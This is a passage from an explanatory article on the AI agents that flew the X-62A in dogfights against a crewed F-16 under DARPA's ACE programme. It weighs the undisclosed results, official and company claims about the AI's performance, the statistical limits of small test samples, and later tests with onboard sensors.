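Engineers could make such changes overnight only because the agents practised in simulation. However, the simulation did not quite match the real jet. Hefron had reported differences after the December flights and, according to Defense One, told reporters in April 2024 that some remained. Hefron did not list them publicly either time.

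Even a small difference between the simulator and the real jet can matter in a gunfight. At 600 miles per hour and 5 g, a jet turns about 10 degrees per second. If it responds a tenth of a second later than the simulator predicts, its nose is about one degree off the predicted direction. Under the AlphaDogfight rules, that was roughly the difference between a hit and a miss. This is only an illustration, since there is no public evidence that delay was among the problems the team found.

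Some differences between simulation and real flight may not have appeared in 2023 because, according to DefenseScoop, the X-62A's tests before 2026 relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs. The 2023 flights could test whether the real jet moved as the simulator predicted, but they were a weaker test of whether an agent could handle the errors and gaps in real sensor data.

According to Copp, the team fed data from the flights back into the simulator so that the AI could learn from them. Gray told Copp that until you actually fly, "it's all guesswork". Seventeen hours of flying is very little experience for an agent that can practise millions of dogfights a day on a computer, but data from those hours can improve the practice. If the simulated jet turns too quickly, for example, engineers can use the data to correct it, making every later practice fight more realistic.

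## Who won, and how good was the AI?

DARPA and the Air Force disclosed the September 2023 dogfights on 17 April 2024 but did not say who had won. On a press call two days later, Valpiani said the agents had "performed well in general", according to Breaking Defense. He and Hefron refused to give the win-loss ratio, with Valpiani citing national security and Hefron citing classification.

Later official accounts don't give the score either. DARPA's *ACE* page says the combat demonstrations continued in 2024 but omits the results. In July 2026, DARPA wrote that the X-62A flights had proved an agent could fly a fighter in a dogfight, but it didn't say how well the agent fought. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* (2026) reports that by September 2026, AI systems "routinely" flew mock dogfights within visual range.

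### Does the score matter?

Hefron told reporters that asking who won did not capture the nuance of the testing. He said the team had many objectives, mainly to show that it could safely test AI agents in air combat.

He has a point, because a win-loss ratio depends heavily on how the fights begin. Let *f* be the share of fights with a given kind of start and *p* the agent's chance of winning from it. The overall win rate is then

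$$W = f_{\text{off}}\,p_{\text{off}} + f_{\text{neutral}}\,p_{\text{neutral}} + f_{\text{def}}\,p_{\text{def}}$$

Suppose an agent wins 80 percent of its offensive starts, 50 percent of its neutral ones and 10 percent of its defensive ones. If half the fights are defensive and the rest are split equally, it wins 37.5 percent overall. If half are offensive instead, it wins 55 percent. The team also tried several agents, so a single win ratio would mislead anyone who didn't know the mix. Publishing the results for each agent and each kind of start would solve this problem, so it doesn't justify publishing nothing.

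Hefron's argument is also hard to reconcile with Valpiani's definition of trust. According to Defense One, Valpiani told reporters that an agent earns trust if it achieves the objectives of the dogfight while complying with the safety and ethical norms that pilots follow. An agent could comply with every norm and still fail to achieve the objectives, for example by flying straight and level until the F-16 shot it down. The clean safety record covers only the norms, and the score would help show whether the AI achieved the objectives.

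National security is a better reason for silence, since the score would help rival air forces judge American progress. The silence doesn't indicate who won, because the Air Force might want to hide a high score from China, and a low one would have been embarrassing while it was asking for money for AI-flown drones.

### What people have claimed

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, made the first claim about the AI's performance in December 2023, four months before the dogfights were disclosed. He told the Reagan National Defense Forum that DARPA had just briefed him on combat between crewed and uncrewed fighters. "The AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test," he said, according to DefenseScoop. Kendall didn't say whether the AI was winning in the air or in a simulator, so his remark doesn't establish who won the September dogfights. He may well have meant simulation,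 where Hefron later said the AI consistently beat human pilots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Kendall attributed the wins to reaction time, saying that the best pilot takes a few tenths of a second to do something and the AI takes a microsecond. This greatly exaggerates the AI's advantage. An agent can act only when it next updates the controls, however fast it calculates, and Heron's agent did so about ten times a second in 2020. The jet then needs time to roll and build up a turn, whoever is flying. Saving two tenths of a second is still useful, since a jet at 600 miles per hour travels 176 feet in that time.

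Kendall also had a policy to defend. He had said that ACE's successes contributed to his decision to go ahead with collaborative combat aircraft, the drones that the Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force plans to spend billions of dollars on them.

In April 2024, Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's co-founder and president, told The War Zone that the company's AI fighter pilot won 99.9 percent of its engagements, which he called "superhuman". He didn't say who the opponents were or where the fights took place, and his company sells the product.

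Tseng's number cannot come from the September dogfights. It takes at least 1,000 fights to record a win rate of 99.9 percent with even one loss, and the whole programme had made 21 test flights by then. Even for an agent that had never lost, the number of straight wins needed to be 95 percent confident of a true win rate of at least 99.9 percent is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 3{,}000$$

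Only a simulator could realistically provide that many fights. The win rate in a simulator depends on the opponent, and an agent can beat a weak one almost every time.

### Kendall's flight

On 2 May 2024, Kendall sat in the front seat of the X-62A, with a safety pilot behind him, while it fought a crewed F-16. He started the agent with a button on his control stick. He said afterwards that they went through "about 10 or a dozen" situations with three versions of the software, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* (2024). A Fox News opinion piece (2024) quotes him as saying that the AI flew for "a minute or two" at a time, so it was in control for perhaps 10 to 24 minutes of the hour-long flight. In the Air Force's own account, *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*, Hatch and Kozaitis report that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the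 controls during several test runs, but they give no score.

Six days later, Kendall called it "roughly an even fight" and said the F-16's pilot was very good, with two or three thousand hours of experience. He thought the AI would have done better than a less experienced pilot. He also said the technology was "not quite ready yet".

This is the most informative public claim about how well the agents fight. Kendall saw the fights himself and described the opponent and the number of situations. He also didn't announce a win, though he had good reason to.

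Still, the meaning of "even" is unclear. Defense One's *AI-powered F-16 impresses ride-along SECAF in dogfight* (2024) reports that Kendall described the X-62A at one point chasing the F-16 in a circle, with each side trying to get into position to launch a missile. Two similar jets can circle for some time without either getting a shot, so "even" might have meant that neither side won often. Kendall is an engineer and former Army officer, not a fighter pilot, and his remark about less experienced pilots was a guess about fights he had not seen.

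His verdict also came eight months after the September dogfights, and the developers had kept working on the software. But SlashGear's *A Human Pilot Battled An AI-Controlled F-16 In A Real Dogfight* seems to treat "about even" as the result of the 2023 tests.

The Air Force let the Associated Press watch Kendall's flight, and Copp reported in the agency's story that some AI versions being tested on the X-62A were "already beating human pilots in air-to-air combat". The fights could still have been even overall, because one version could win often while another lost. Copp doesn't attribute the claim to anyone or say how many fights the AI won. It is also unclear whether any of the wins came in September 2023, because testing had continued into 2024.

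"Performed well" is therefore the only public verdict that definitely refers to the September dogfights.

### How little a dozen fights can show

Suppose that Kendall had watched exactly 12 fights and each side had won six. That would not mean that the AI had a 50 percent chance of winning the next one. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which gives a range of plausible true win rates after an agent wins a fraction *p̂* of *n* fights:

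$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With six wins in 12 fights, the 95 percent confidence interval for the agent's win rate runs from about 25 to 75 percent. Either an agent that usually loses or one that usually wins could have produced this result.

The formula assumes that every fight is an independent trial of the same agent from the same kind of start, which Kendall's fights were not. If each of the three versions had flown four fights and won two, the range for each would be about 15 to 85 percent. The human pilot's fatigue or learning could also skew the results.

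The team would need about 380 fights, or 32 flights like Kendall's, with an unchanged agent to narrow the range to five percentage points either side of 50. ACE was set up to change the software often, which helped the developers improve the agents but made it unlikely that any version would fight often enough for anyone to measure its win rate precisely.

The secret score from September would probably have the same problem. Even if the jets fought 47 times, near the high end of what the flight counts suggest, an even split would be consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 36 to 64 percent. A very lopsided score would be more informative, provided that neither jet started with an advantage.

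### How the agent knew where the F-16 was

As in the AlphaDogfight Trials, the AI agent didn't have to find its opponent. The F-16 sent its position and other information about its state over a data link to the X-62A, which passed them to the agent. Hefron said on the April 2024 press call that the team had fitted pods to both jets to create the link, according to The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies*.

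Hefron said that the data still contained noise and was not as clean as in a simulation, although Valpiani called it "perfect state data" on the same call. Neither gave a size for the errors. Some kinds of error would hardly matter. If a message arrives a tenth of a second late, an F-16 flying at 600 miles per hour has moved 88 feet since sending it. But if the message includes the jet's velocity, software can work out where the jet should be now. Even if the F-16 is accelerating sideways at 5 g, the estimate is off by only

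$$\tfrac{1}{2}at^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 161 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.8\ \text{feet}$$

Chase Kohler, an Air Force spokesman at Edwards, gave a somewhat different account in 2026. He said that in the earlier dogfights human operators locked onto the targets while the AI flew, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. Both accounts could be true if a person handled the lock for a simulated weapon while the data link gave the agent the F-16's position. The magazine dates those dogfights to 2024, so Kohler may have had later flights in mind. For September 2023, Hefron is the better source because he ran the programme and was answering a direct question about how the agents kept track of the fight.

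*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) supports Hefron's account. Search, an Air Force test pilot, writes that the agent received all the data it needed from its adversary instead of from sensors. He notes that fewer than 100 numbers might be enough to describe the adversary's state, while real sensors could produce megabits of data every second that a computer would first have to interpret.

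The X-62A needed this help because it had no sensors that covered every direction. A radar in the nose covers only a cone in front of the jet, and in a dogfight the opponent is often outside that cone. Suppose two jets are flying round the same circle, and the opponent is ahead by an angle *θ*, measured from the centre of the circle. The opponent then appears *θ*/2 off the pursuer's nose, which is 90 degrees when the jets are on opposite sides of the circle. A radar that covered 60 degrees to either side would lose the opponent once it was more than a third of the circle ahead.

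Cameras all around the jet could keep the opponent in view, but a flat image doesn't directly show the opponent's distance or closing speed. Human pilots say that losing sight of the opponent means losing the fight. They have to keep looking over their shoulders and judging distance and closing speed by eye, while turning so hard that it's difficult to move their heads.

The agent did not have to find its opponent in September 2023, because the F-16 reported its position. The same was probably true in May 2024, since the X-62A still lacked the sensors to find another aircraft. An even fight under those conditions suggests that the agent would have done worse against an equally good pilot whose jet did not report its position. But the X-62A may have been unable to turn as hard as the F-16, which would have handicapped the agent.

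Valpiani defended the data link as a way to test one thing at a time. If an agent with poor sensors loses, engineers can't easily tell whether it flew badly or failed to detect its opponent. This approach seems sensible for a first test, but it makes the results weak evidence of how the AI would perform against an enemy that is trying to hide.

### What else the test left out

The agent fought a single F-16 at close range while flying the X-62A, which was imitating an F-16. Valpiani saw this matchup as an advantage for testing because pilots understand F-16 against F-16 tactics very well. In a war, an agent would also meet aircraft that turn and accelerate differently, often several at once and at much longer range.

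It would also have to cope with jamming and unreliable sensors. Search notes that radar warning receivers can report threats that don't exist, radars can give ambiguous distances and speeds, and infrared cameras can lose a target that doesn't stand out against the sky. Without GPS, a jet may have to rely on inertial navigation, which estimates the jet's position from its movements and can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more.

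That drift, about 81 feet a minute, would quickly spoil even the help the agent had in 2023. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a shot from 3,000 feet had to pass within 52 feet of the target. If the data link depended on GPS and both jets lost GPS, one jet's drift alone could exceed that distance in about 40 seconds.

### What has flown since

Later tests have addressed some of these gaps one at a time. In autumn 2025, in a project called Have Remy, students at the Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin tested whether agents could dodge simulated missiles. They flew at least five agents in about half a dozen flights, Aerospace America reported. The agents had trained in simplified simulations with randomly varied physics, in the hope that learning to cope with many slightly different versions would prepare them for the real jet.

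Some of the flying was strange. To turn left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose away, lifting the crew out of their seats. A human pilot would normally bank left and pull. Participants said the goal was to see whether the agents' skills carried over from simulation to flight, and that the skills did carry over. They didn't give the share of missiles dodged, but that figure would be hard to interpret because some missiles were impossible to avoid.

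In April 2026, the X-62A made 27 intercepts of a T-38 in a test called HAVE HEAT, using its own sensor to find a real aircraft. Kohler (2026), in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes how an agent used live data from an infrared pod to steer the jet towards its target. This time the AI itself locked onto the target. The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI 'Brain'* explains that the pod detects heat and sends out no signal, so it doesn't reveal the jet's position, and radio jamming doesn't affect it.

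HAVE HEAT removed the main shortcut of the 2023 test, but it tested intercepts, which are easier than dogfights because the agent can keep the target in front of the jet, where the pod can detect it. A dogfight opponent tries to get behind the jet. The Air Force and Lockheed have not said whether the T-38 tried to escape. They also have not said how many intercepts the agent attempted, so we can't calculate a success rate from its 27 successes.

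By July 2026, modified standard F-16s from the VENOM project (Viper Experimentation and Next-Gen Operations Mode) had joined the tests. DARPA said engineers had automated the jets' sensors as well as their flight controls. Hefron had said in 2024 that these jets would be able to sense their surroundings in ways the X-62A could not. DARPA did not mention a dogfight with a crewed jet in its announcement. It plans to use the aircraft mainly to develop AI for combat beyond visual range, with several aircraft at once. That is closer to the job of the Air Force's planned drones, which Kendall said were better suited to long-range attacks than to dogfights.

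The X-62A is also getting a new radar. Kohler told Air & Space Forces Magazine that installation should finish by the end of 2026 and that more elaborate tests would resume in early 2027. The War Zone's *New Radar Sought To Help X-62A Test Jet Take Next Leap* reports that in 2024 the Air Force was looking for a radar that machine-learning software could control directly and whose raw data the software could process. A radar in the nose will help the jet find distant aircraft, but it will still lose track of a dogfight opponent that moves too far to the side.
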